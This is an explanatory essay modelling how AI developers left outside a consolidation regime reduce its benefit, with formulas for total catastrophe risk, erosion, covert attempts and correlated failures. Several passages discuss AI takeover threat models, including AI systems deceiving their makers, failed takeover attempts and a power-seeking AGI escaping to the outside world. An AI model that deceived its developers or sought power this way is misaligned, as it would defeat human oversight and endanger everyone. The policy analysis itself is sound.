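# How much AI developers outside a consolidation regime reduce its benefit: models of total catastrophe risk

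## What consolidation, outsiders and critical attempts are

A consolidation regime puts several frontier AI developers (those building the most capable systems of the day) into one project or under one binding set of limits. Its advocates want fewer parties to make dangerous attempts at very powerful AI, and want those that still do to take more time. No government has set up such a regime. If one did, some developers would probably stay outside it, such as a company in a country that had not joined or a laboratory that a member state had hidden from inspectors. Any of these outsiders could still cause the catastrophe that the regime was meant to prevent, so its benefit depends partly on what they do.

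### Critical attempts

A critical attempt is the building or deployment of an AI system powerful enough that a failure could be an irreversible catastrophe. The term adapts a phrase of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay he first published in 2022, argues that humanity must align AI (get it to pursue the aims its makers intend) on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everybody if its aims are wrong. Ordinary engineering improves by failing and trying again, and Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries researchers would work out alignment too, perhaps in a hundred years. He considers the problem lethal because a failure at this level leaves nobody to make a second try.

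He grants that developers can learn a lot beforehand from weaker systems. But he expects many of the problems of a superintelligence (a system far better than people at every kind of thinking) to show up only once a system is already dangerous, and a patch that worked on the weaker system may fail on the stronger one. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, drew the same distinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book the two men published in 2025. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Soares argues that there is a gap between "before" and "after", and that the solution has to exist before the first superintelligence does because developers can't use trial and error afterwards.

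Yudkowsky returned to the point in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, with the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. Nobody could repair it on site, so its engineers built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, including a fix, which shows that a means of correction can't repair errors that disable it.

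Other researchers expect to learn more from the failures that come before a critical attempt. Paul Christiano, who wrote a long reply to the 2022 essay, thinks that experiments short of the critical level will reveal a lot about which methods work, much as in other research and development. AI systems may try to deceive their makers while they are still bad at it, or attempt a takeover that fails, and either would give researchers something to study. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* he considers a situation in which a single AI agent could take over the world without help from other AI agents. He thinks people can avoid this situation by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each system. Some other kinds of takeover look harder to prevent while superhuman agents work throughout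 the economy. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book listed what happens before the first superhuman system among the questions they had left open.

Much of this disagreement is over how much of what developers learn on safe systems still holds on dangerous ones. Both camps accept that weak systems teach developers something and that nobody could undo a failure that killed everybody. A probability model represents the dispute as one parameter, the chance that a critical attempt ends in catastrophe. Someone who trusts gradual learning will set it low and Yudkowsky will set it close to 1, but both can use the same equations.

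### What consolidation could change

Proposals differ in how tightly they would bind developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a merger of all Western work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of thinking). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than many near-frontier models of 2025 had used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and the halt could last for decades.

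Plan A, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is looser. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that American and Chinese companies would keep training their own models, but only in data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect, and under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise together. When the models reached about the level of the best human minds, the companies would stop for roughly ten years and use their existing AI systems to work on alignment.

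All of these could lower risk by reducing the number of critical attempts. If five companies each build a system that could end in catastrophe, all five attempts have to go well, through luck or competence, whereas only one has to go well if the companies build a single system together.

They could also lower risk by giving the remaining attempt more time and care. Competing projects have a reason to hurry. Forethought points out that hurrying makes it harder to invest in safety and to slow down between human-level and superintelligent AI, when extra months would help most. A merged project has no domestic rival to beat. It can also pool its members' chips, which might put it further ahead of foreign rivals and allow it to pause later.

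The benefit of making fewer attempts depends on how dangerous each one is. Yudkowsky thinks nearly any attempt with present methods ends in disaster, in which case going from five attempts to one changes almost nothing and only the added time could help. If the risk of each attempt is a few percent, going from five to one greatly reduces the total risk even without the added time.

Forethought is unconvinced by the case for a merger. China might centralise its own development in response, which could shrink the Western lead. Separate companies also compete on safety to some extent, scrutinising each other's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible, and a merger would remove their reason to do so. Forethought's tentative best guess is that centralisation would do net harm, mainly because a single project so close to the government would hold enough power to make a coup or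 a permanent dictatorship more likely. Models that count only catastrophes from failed attempts leave out that danger, so a regime could do well in them and still be a bad idea.

### Who stays outside

*AGI Ruin* already describes the basic worry about outsiders. Computing hardware is widespread and methods keep improving, so weaker and weaker actors can build what only the leader could build before. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they delay the danger without removing it. A leader who builds a weak, safe system does not prevent a less careful competitor from building a strong one six months later.

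The most capable outsider would probably be a rival state's open programme. Its companies work in plain sight, under their own government's rules, and have simply not joined. (If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues guess, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.)

A covert project runs inside a country that has signed the agreement, on chips that its government has hidden from the inspectors. The chips might be in what Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, calls a "black site data center". Plan A assumes that each side would hide some chips.

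An illicit group has no state behind it, so it would have to steal the weights of a finished model (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) or wait until ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous one. Astral Codex Ten expects agreements between distrustful parties to become impossible at that stage, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

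Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 give an idea of coverage in practice, although neither is a consolidation regime because they don't merge developers or set binding limits on what they build. On 29 September, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the audit reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. These commitments are voluntary, though Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution"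 crowns day of accelerating ambition*. China and the United States had agreed the week before on a channel for handling AI incidents, which is far short of joint limits.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the official list of nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, the extra company being Sakana AI. The developers committed to disclose known risks and to keep the ability to shut down the models they control, even during training. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. xAI is not on the official list either.

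If both texts had been binding, Google, Meta and xAI would have been inside the Accord but outside the Paris Call, and every Chinese developer would have been outside both. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts.

### The quantities in the models

The simplest models need five symbols:

- *k* is the number of developers that would join the regime.
- *p* is the probability that any one of those developers causes a catastrophe if it stays separate.
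- *q* is the probability that the bloc, which is what the members become once they have joined, causes a catastrophe in its one critical attempt.
- *m* is the number of outsiders.
- *r* is the probability that any one outsider causes a catastrophe.

Fewer attempts then means that *k* attempts become one, and more time and care means that *q* is lower than *p*. Counting the bloc as a single attempt is accurate for a merged project. For a regime like Plan A, it favors consolidation, since several companies might each build a critical system once the governments had raised the ceiling far enough. Under a halt, *q* applies to the attempt made when the halt ends.

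The simplest models also assume independence, meaning that whether one developer causes a catastrophe doesn't affect the chance that another does. Suppose two developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (the numbers here and below are made up for illustration). The chance that both avoid it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the total risk is 19 percent. Adding the two risks would give 20 percent, because addition counts twice the case in which both fail. The total is still 19 percent if the developers act in turn and a catastrophe caused by the first stops the second from acting, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Developers who share methods may fail for the same reasons, and then multiplying the chances in this way no longer gives the right total.

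Since probabilities do not simply add up, it helps to have a quantity that does. The cumulative hazard is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of no catastrophe:

*H* = −ln(1 − *R*), where *R* is the total risk.

A developer with a 10 percent risk contributes a hazard of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Two such developers contribute 0.211, which converts back to a probability of 1 − e^(−0.211), the same 19 percent as before. Hazards can be added this way for any number of independent attempts. The hazard nearly equals the probability when the risk is small but is much larger when the risk is large, so a 90 percent risk corresponds to a hazard of 2.3.

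Erosion is the share of the risk reduction from full consolidation that is lost because some developers stay outside:

erosion = (risk with outsiders − risk under full consolidation) / (risk with no regime − risk under full consolidation)

Under full consolidation, everyone who could make a critical attempt belongs to the bloc, so the risk is *q*. With no regime, the *k* would-be members and the *m* outsiders each make their own attempts. Suppose the total risk is 40 percent with no regime, 10 percent under full consolidation, and 22 percent under a regime that some developers have not joined. Full consolidation would remove 30 percentage points of risk, but the outsiders add back 12, so the erosion is 12/30, or 40 percent of the benefit.

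An erosion of 0 means that outsiders take away none of the benefit, and an erosion of 1 means that the partial regime does no better than having none. Values above 1 are possible if the regime provokes outsiders into taking risks they would not otherwise have taken, which is close to Forethought's worry about China. The fraction only makes sense when full consolidation lowers the risk, because otherwise there is no benefit to erode. Erosion also doesn't show how much risk the outsiders add, so it needs the total risk beside it. Losing 40 percent of a 30-point reduction adds 12 points of risk, while losing 40 percent of a 1-point reduction adds only 0.4 points.

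Models like these are for comparing policies, not forecasting. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, while Yudkowsky thinks it is nearly certain on the present course, and there is no record of past critical attempts that could resolve the disagreement. A modeller can still hold the uncertain inputs fixed, change one policy at a time, and compare how much each change lowers the total risk. One change might bring another developer into the bloc, and another might make one outsider more careful. Sometimes the ranking is the same for every plausible input. When it isn't, the modeller learns which input would be worth measuring.

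## How the number and carelessness of outsiders change total risk

The calculation for two independent developers extends to any number of them. With *k* would-be members and *m* outsiders all making their own attempts, the total risk is

risk with no regime = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* × (1 − *r*)^*m*

A regime replaces the *k* separate attempts with one attempt of risk *q* and leaves the outsiders as they were:

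risk with outsiders = 1 − (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*)^*m*

Write *S* for (1 − *r*)^*m*, the chance that no outsider causes a catastrophe. With full consolidation at *q*, the definition of erosion becomes

erosion = (1 − *q*)(1 − *S*) / (1 − *q* − (1 − *p*)^*k* × *S*)

The top line is the probability that the bloc succeeds and an outsider fails anyway.

These formulas leave out shared causes of failure and the chance that a successful first system stops a dangerous later one. They also use the same value for the outsiders' risk *r* with and without the regime, although a regime could make outsiders hurry. Still, treating the risks as independent is a common starting point. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a simulation of a leading developer and a follower, treats the follower as an independent source of global catastrophe because nothing paces its safety practices.

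### Ten developers, some of them outside

Suppose there are ten developers, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a bloc of any size would reduce its own risk to 5 percent. These numbers, like those in the examples below, are illustrations, not estimates. With no regime, the probability that none of the ten causes a catastrophe is 0.9^10, or 0.349, so the total risk is 65 percent. If all ten join, the total risk is 5 percent. Full consolidation therefore reduces total risk by 60 percentage points.

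If one of the ten stays outside, the bloc and the outsider both succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the total risk is 14.5 percent. The outsider reduces the 60-point benefit by 9.5 points, an erosion of 16 percent. With three outside, the total risk is 31 percent and the erosion is 43 percent.

The table adds two cases in which each outsider is careless and has a 30 percent risk. The risk without a regime is also higher in these cases, because those developers would have made their careless attempts anyway.

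| Outsiders (of ten developers) | Risk with no regime | Risk with outsiders | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 10% | 65.1% | 14.5% | 16% |
| Three at 10% | 65.1% | 30.7% | 43% |
| One at 30% | 72.9% | 33.5% | 42% |
| Three at 30% | 83.6% | 67.4% | 79% |

In every row the share of the benefit lost is larger than the share of developers outside. This is partly because failures overlap. When nine developers are outside, there is a good chance that several of them would fail, and recruiting only one of those would not prevent a catastrophe. Recruiting one of nine outsiders, each with a 10 percent risk, lowers the total risk by 4.1 percentage points, while recruiting the last one lowers it by 9.5. A regime that grows one member at a time will therefore look disappointing at first, but later members will reduce the risk by more.

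This effect is stronger when attempts are more dangerous, so it matters whether 10 percent is a sensible figure. The best-known estimates are for AI as a whole. Scher and colleagues quote the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who puts the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts it at 10 to 25 percent. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. If the total were 20 percent and came from ten independent developers, each developer's risk would be about 2.2 percent. If the bloc's risk were again half of one developer's, three outsiders would bring the total to 7.5 percent, and the erosion would be 34 percent. If each developer's risk were 50 percent and the bloc's 25 percent, the erosion would be 88 percent. So the more dangerous someone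 thinks critical attempts are, the more reason they have to insist on nearly complete membership.

### Six times as high, or less than half

Three outsiders at 10 percent each leave a total risk of 30.7 percent. Critics of the regime can correctly say this is six times the bloc's own 5 percent, while supporters can correctly say it is less than half the 65.1 percent risk without the regime. They disagree only about which baseline to use.

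AI companies face the same problem when they report a new model's risk. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), a developer can compare its model with either a world without modern AI or the most risk-enabling models already available, and companies do not consistently specify in their safety policies which they mean.

The right baseline for judging a consolidation regime depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to set one up should compare the 30.7 percent risk with 65.1 percent, the risk without a regime. If it already has a regime and is deciding how much to offer the three holdouts, it should compare 30.7 percent with the 5 percent risk that could be achieved if they joined.

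In this example, the regime nearly doubles the probability of survival, from 34.9 to 69.3 percent. With three outsiders at 30 percent, it also nearly doubles it, from 16.4 to 32.6 percent. The regime replaces (1 − *p*)^*k* with 1 − *q* and leaves the outsiders' factor unchanged, so it multiplies the chance of survival by the same amount however careless the outsiders are. Careless outsiders still reduce the gain in percentage points, here from 34.4 to 16.2, because they lower the chance of survival that the regime multiplies.

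### One careless outsider against several average ones

In the table, one outsider at 30 percent does slightly more damage than three at 10 percent. The cumulative hazard gives the exact rate of exchange. An outsider at 30 percent contributes −ln 0.7, or 0.357, against 0.105 for one at 10 percent. The ratio is

ln 0.7 / ln 0.9 ≈ 3.4

so one careless outsider is equivalent to about 3.4 average ones. The answer isn't exactly 3 because average outsiders sometimes fail together, and those overlaps waste some of their combined risk. The rate gets steeper as carelessness grows: an outsider at 50 percent equals 6.6 average ones, and one at 90 percent equals 22.

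This makes the number of members a poor measure of coverage. Suppose the bloc's risk is 5 percent and three developers remain outside, one with a risk of 30 percent and two with 10 percent each. The total risk is 46 percent. Recruiting one of the 10 percent developers lowers it to 40 percent, and recruiting the 30 percent developer lowers it to 23 percent, though either adds only one member.

A careless developer might bring its habits into the bloc, but in this example admitting it would raise total risk only if the bloc's own risk rose from 5 percent to more than 33.5 percent. If the developer refuses to join, giving it safety methods that cut its risk from 30 percent to 10 percent would still bring total risk down to 31 percent. That is two thirds of the reduction that recruiting it would achieve.

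Carelessness can also move in the wrong direction, for instance if China hurries in response to a Western merger, as Forethought fears. Take the case of three outsiders who start at 10 percent each. If the regime frightened them into cutting corners until each reached about 28 percent, it would have cancelled its entire benefit. With only one outsider, that developer would have to go from 10 percent to 63 percent. A regime with few outsiders can therefore survive a lot of provocation, and a regime with several can't. (Why developers take more or less care in response to rivals is a question about competition, which the formulas here simply take as given.)

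Each outsider can also use the overlap between failures as an excuse. Starting from a bloc at 5 percent risk, a first outsider at 30 percent adds 28.5 percentage points, a second adds 20 and a third adds 14. The third can say that the risk was already high and that it added comparatively little. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has said something similar about the AI race, that he takes part because he believes it would happen without him.

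The essay *Marginal risk is BS* rejects the use of this reasoning in AI policy. There are only three to ten frontier developers, so on a naive count each one's marginal risk is between a third and a tenth of the total. If the total is unacceptable, a tenth of it probably is too. If ten companies each permit themselves one more percentage point of risk a month, the total rises by about ten points a month.

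A commenter on the essay gave an example in which each developer has an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligence, each system has a 10 percent chance of being safe, and the first one built decides the outcome. Two developers give an 86.4 percent chance of doom and three give 89.28 percent, so the third adds less than 3 points. The essay's author conceded that the naive count works best when risks are small. Without the assumption that the first system decides the outcome, the third developer would cut the remaining chance of survival by 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), so adding only a few points to the total risk is a weak excuse.

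### The floor

Set *q* to zero, so that the bloc's own system is perfectly safe. The total risk is then

floor = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*

and no amount of care inside the bloc can lower it further. The floor is 10 percent for one outsider at 10 percent and 27 percent for three. One outsider at 30 percent sets it at 30 percent, and three set it at 66 percent.

With three outsiders at 30 percent, total risk is 67.4 percent and the floor is 65.7 percent, so the bloc can lower the total by at most 1.7 points, however much it spends on its own safety. Cutting each outsider's risk from 30 to 28 percent would lower it by 2.9 points. In general, perfecting the bloc's system lowers total risk by *q* × (1 − *r*)^*m*, because the bloc's failure makes a difference only when all the outsiders succeed.

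The bloc's care still matters, because it keeps *q* as low as 5 percent. If there were no outsiders, total risk would depend only on that care. But once *q* is low, further effort usually reduces total risk more when it is directed at outsiders. The bloc could publish its safety methods, pay for inspections or make joining more attractive. Each of these lowers *r* or *m*, and therefore the floor.

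Outsiders may also raise *q*. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes safety frameworks in which AI companies allow themselves weaker mitigations once a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. If a regime's rules had such a clause, one careless outsider could lead every member to loosen its standards. Suppose this raised the bloc's risk from 5 percent back to 10 percent, while three outsiders each had a risk of 10 percent. Total risk would rise from 30.7 to 34.4 percent. This increase is smaller than the one the outsiders cause directly, but it is easy to avoid.

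### Counting attempts instead of developers

The calculations so far assume that each developer makes one critical attempt. Biosafety researchers have used the same formula for years without that simplification. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) gives the chance that at least one laboratory working on dangerous flu viruses will let one escape as 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *Y*), where *p* is the chance of an escape from one laboratory in one year, *N* is the number of laboratories and *Y* is the number of years. Ten laboratories working for ten years make a hundred laboratory-years, each with its own chance of an escape.

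The basic rate came from American records for 2004 to 2010, which showed four undetected or unreported infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape over a hundred laboratory-years is 18 percent. The worst-case rate, 2.4 percent a year, was derived from an official assessment of a planned facility in Kansas. Laboratories twelve times as careless would therefore raise the chance of an escape to 91 percent, with no change in their number.

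Klotz and Sylvester then multiplied the 91 percent by a 30 percent chance that an escaped virus starts a pandemic, and got 27 percent. This treats multiple escapes as if they were only one. At 2.4 percent a year, 100 laboratory-years produce an average of 2.4 escapes, each of which could start a pandemic. Applying the 30 percent to each escape separately gives 1 − (1 − 0.024 × 0.3)^100, or 51 percent. Anyone who uses the formula for AI can make the same mistake by estimating the chance of at least one failure and then multiplying it by the chance that a single failure is catastrophic.

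The Kansas facility also shows how unreliable estimates of *r* may be. The Department of Homeland Security first estimated a risk of about 70 percent over the facility's fifty-year life, and later revised this to 0.11 percent. A committee of the National Research Council called the lower figure overly optimistic. The two estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand per year, even though they concern a single building and a kind of accident with a long record, which critical attempts lack.

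For AI, let each outsider make *a* attempts. The outsiders' factor in the formula becomes (1 − *r*)^(*m* × *a*). One outsider that builds three critical systems, each with a 10 percent risk, adds as much risk as three outsiders that build one each. Persuading it to stop after the first reduces risk as much as recruiting two of those single-system developers. Multiple attempts raise the bloc's risk too. If the regime were loose and its seven members each made a critical attempt at 5 percent risk, the bloc's own risk would be 30 percent. With three outsiders at 10 percent, the total would be 49 percent, compared with 31 percent if the members merged into a single project.

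*AI doom is not only disjunctive* gives speculative probabilities for the first AGI project: a 35 percent chance that the system is the kind that would seek power, a 25 percent chance that developers then fail to align it, a 75 percent chance that it gets access to the outside world, and an 80 percent chance that it is strong enough to take over. The product is 5.25 percent. The author's overall figure is higher, about 25 percent, because many developers will build many such systems over the years. It would take between five and six independent attempts at 5.25 percent each to reach 25 percent. The author expects far more than six attempts, but also expects later ones to be safer and thinks their outcomes are highly correlated, so together they are equivalent to a small number of independent attempts.

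Over a longer period, the number of possible outsiders may grow. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled how long a civilisation lasts once many people have the power to end it, and estimated a median of decades to centuries for ours. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, note that Sotos uses the same equation as they do, but object that he holds the number of dangerous actors constant. With a hundred groups, each running a risk of 0.001 percent a year, the total risk takes a century to reach 10 percent. When they let the number of groups grow exponentially, catastrophe goes from very unlikely to nearly certain in about a decade. Making the technology ten times safer delays this by only about five years, because the number of groups grows roughly tenfold in that time.

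Shovelain and Turchin's curves are rough (the draft still has question marks next to some of the equations) and assign every group the same risk, but the comparison between a fixed and a growing number of outsiders is still useful for a consolidation regime. Negotiators can work through a fixed group of three outsiders one at a time. If hardware and methods become cheap enough for new outsiders to keep appearing, the regime has to recruit them as fast as *m* grows, and it would do better to control the chips or use the years it has gained.

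A precaution that every actor adopts helps in both situations, since it lowers the risk of each attempt. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens after one laboratory worker catches a virus like the original strain of COVID-19. Without routine tests, 42 percent of the runs led to an outbreak of fifty or more people. Weekly tests reduced this to 30 percent under pessimistic assumptions and 20 percent under optimistic ones. A laboratory can test its workers without joining any agreement, and an AI developer outside a regime could likewise adopt a cheap precaution.

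### Covert attempts

The hardest outsiders to count are the hidden ones. Inspectors might think that about one covert attempt is likely, without being able to exclude none or three. A standard way to represent such a number is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when each happens independently and the average is λ (lambda). The probability of exactly *n* attempts is e^(−λ) λ^*n* / *n*!, and the world survives *n* attempts with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. Summing over every possible *n* gives

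survival = e^(−λ) × e^(λ(1 − *r*)) = e^(−λ*r*)

The cumulative hazard from covert attempts is therefore λ*r*, the expected number of attempts times the risk of each. If λ is 1 and *r* is 30 percent, the chance of surviving all covert attempts is e^(−0.3), or 74 percent. With a 5 percent risk from the bloc as well, the total risk is 30 percent, compared with 33.5 percent for a single known outsider with the same carelessness. The risk is slightly lower when the number of attempts is uncertain because there is a 37 percent chance that no covert attempt happens, which outweighs the chance of two or more.

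Only the product λ*r* matters here, so halving the expected number of covert attempts reduces total risk as much as halving the danger of each. If inspectors have an independent 80 percent chance of stopping each covert attempt, λ falls from 1 to 0.2 and total risk falls from 30 to 10.5 percent. Verification is therefore worth having even if inspectors miss one project in five.

The weak point is the assumption that covert attempts arrive one by one. A thief who publishes the weights of a finished model could set off ten attempts at once. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of such a leak and otherwise no covert attempt. The average number of attempts is still one, but the covert risk falls from 26 percent to 9.7 percent, because nine times out of ten there are no attempts at all. The risk therefore depends not only on the average but also on whether the attempts come from many separate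 secret projects or from one event that a government could guard against.

### Are the developers who stay out less careful?

Which developers stay out can matter more than how many do. Suppose that eight careful developers each carry a risk of 5 percent and two careless ones each carry 30 percent, and that any eight of the ten can form a bloc with a combined risk of 5 percent. If both outsiders are careful, the total risk is 14 percent. If the outsiders are chosen at random, it averages 23 percent. If both are careless, it is 53 percent.

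A well-known argument suggests that the developers who stay out will be those who overestimate the value of going ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who could each take an action that affects everybody. All of them want the common good, and each acts if their own estimate of the action's value, which contains random error, is positive. If the action is harmful, one agent who overestimates its value enough will take it anyway, and this becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who released a few in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm.

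In their model, if each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful action, at least one of *N* agents approves it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The formula for total risk has the same form, but its *p* is the chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe, not the chance that an agent decides to go ahead. If the action's true value is one standard deviation below zero, each agent has a 16 percent chance of misjudging it as positive. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50 percent with four agents and 82 percent with ten. This happens even though no agent in the model is selfish or biased, because the action goes ahead if the most optimistic agent approves it.

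Bostrom and colleagues' model implies that the developer most likely to act alone outside a consolidation regime is the one with the lowest estimate of the danger. This doesn't show that its attempt is more dangerous, because in the model the action has the same value whoever takes it. That conclusion also requires assuming that people who think a thing is safe take fewer precautions with it. The assumption is plausible, and it would make *r* higher than *p*, but it doesn't follow from the model.

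Stuart Armstrong, then also at Oxford, accepts the theory but doubts that it often matters. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he writes that a single city could probably afford to cool the planet with sulphate aerosols, but that it feels very unlikely one would do so over the rest of the world's objections. International negotiation makes the parties share what they know and lets them overrule the few who still object. In drug discovery, a researcher can safely be too optimistic about a molecule because many later stages check for side effects. But Armstrong names three conditions under which such protection is missing: a small chance of a very large disaster, weak regulation and a new technology. He says future AI meets all three. Because there is little data about such disasters, people rely on models and reach very different views, as experts on AI risk have, and this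 puts the most optimistic view further from the truth.

Agents who know about the curse can also correct for it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers scientists deciding whether to publish a possibly dangerous paper. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, and in that case the others have probably seen reasons not to, so a rational scientist becomes more hesitant. If fifteen scientists each judge correctly 75 percent of the time and follow their own judgment, a harmful paper is published with probability 99 percent. If they reason strategically, each one who likes the paper publishes it only about 15 percent of the time, and the chance of publication falls to about 43 percent by the essay's formula, which is much better but still bad. A majority vote would do much better, and a consolidation regime could provide something like one.

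Voting as a remedy depends on everyone abiding by the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each start a geoengineering project. Four agree to hold a vote and respect it, while the fifth wants to vote but will start the project whatever the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the four might reasonably exclude the fifth. Excluding it may be fair and would give it a reason to commit to the result, but wouldn't prevent it from starting the project anyway.

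There are also good reasons for staying out. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the curse also occurs in reverse, when one party can spoil something valuable by refusing to take part, as when a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it. In that case the party with the lowest opinion of the agreement decides. A developer can have a low opinion of an agreement without having a low estimate of the danger. It could share Forethought's fear that a single project would concentrate too much power, think that a merger would leave too few independent experts to expose malpractice, or think the regime's safety rules too weak and prefer its own stricter ones. A developer that refuses for such reasons might well have an *r* below the bloc's *q*, though it would still add a second attempt.

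History also gives refusers some support. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, but they reply that past scholars may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone helped them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on the concession about mavericks. The historical record is a poor guide to critical attempts, where one failure would outweigh any number of mavericks' successes.

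A missing signature on one of the 2026 agreements is weak evidence that a developer is generally careless. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, but they did sign the White House Accord. The Call is also still open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text is too weak, a criticism a careful developer could share. A company whose government has stayed out may have had no choice, in which case its absence is not evidence of how careful its engineers are.

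A high *r* is easier to justify for covert projects and illicit groups. They can't ask outside experts to check their work without giving themselves away, and they have already accepted the risk of breaking an agreement or a law. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* also predicts that developers outside the specialist laboratories will be much less cautious, but offers no data. A modeller could reasonably start by assuming that a rival country's open programme carries the same risk as the would-be members' programmes, and that a hidden one carries much more.

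## When developers fail for the same reasons

The formulas so far assume that developers fail independently. But frontier developers train similar systems on similar data and hope to align them with similar techniques. If one of those techniques stops working on very capable systems, it will probably stop working for everyone who relies on it. Such correlated failures change both how much a consolidation regime can reduce the risk of catastrophe and how much of that reduction developers outside it undo.

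### Hard for everyone or easy for everyone

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that alignment is so hard that every critical attempt fails, and a 90 percent chance that it is so easy that every attempt succeeds. (This example and those below are illustrations, not estimates.) Each developer has a 10 percent chance of failing, as before. The total risk from ten developers is also 10 percent, because they all succeed or all fail. The formula for independent failures would give 65 percent.

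Merging the ten into one project does not by itself reduce the risk here. The regime can help only if the bloc uses its extra time to solve the problem in some of the cases where it is hard. If it does so in half of them, its own risk falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. But a single outsider that makes an attempt without the bloc's solution still fails in all the hard cases. This returns the total risk to 10 percent and removes the entire benefit, unless the bloc shares its solution or stops the attempt.

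Yudkowsky is nearly sure that we are in the hard case. Someone much more optimistic could still agree with him that all developers are in the same position.

### One unknown risk shared by all

A less extreme model gives every attempt the same probability *p* of catastrophe, but nobody knows what *p* is. For any particular value of *p* the attempts are independent, so the modeller uses the old formula for each possible value and then takes the average:

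average total risk = 1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Here *n* is the number of attempts and E is the average over the possible values of *p*. With two or more attempts, the total risk is always lower than the independent formula gives for the average *p*. For example, suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 20 percent. Ten attempts then carry a total risk of either 0 or 89 percent, which averages to 45 percent. The independent formula gives 65 percent for the average *p* of 10 percent.

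The average is lower because a catastrophe can only happen once. When *p* is high, later attempts add little risk, since an earlier one would probably have caused the catastrophe already. High values of *p* therefore raise the average total risk by less than low values reduce it.

The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Beta(0.1, 0.9) has a mean of 10 percent but puts most of its weight near the ends: there is a 62 percent chance that *p* is below 1 percent and an 8 percent chance that it is above 50 percent. It suits someone who thinks alignment is probably easy but could turn out to be very hard. The chance that *n* attempts all succeed is then

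0.9/1 × 1.9/2 × 2.9/3 × … × (*n* − 0.1)/*n*

Each factor is the chance that one more attempt succeeds if all the earlier ones did. The first attempt therefore has a 10 percent risk, the second 5 percent and the tenth 1 percent. The risk falls because every success is evidence that *p* is low, not because later developers are more careful.

| Attempts | Independent | Shared *p*, Beta(0.1, 0.9) | All fail or all succeed |
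|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 19.4% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 26.0% | 10.0% |

In the Beta example, ten attempts carry only as much risk as 2.9 independent ones.

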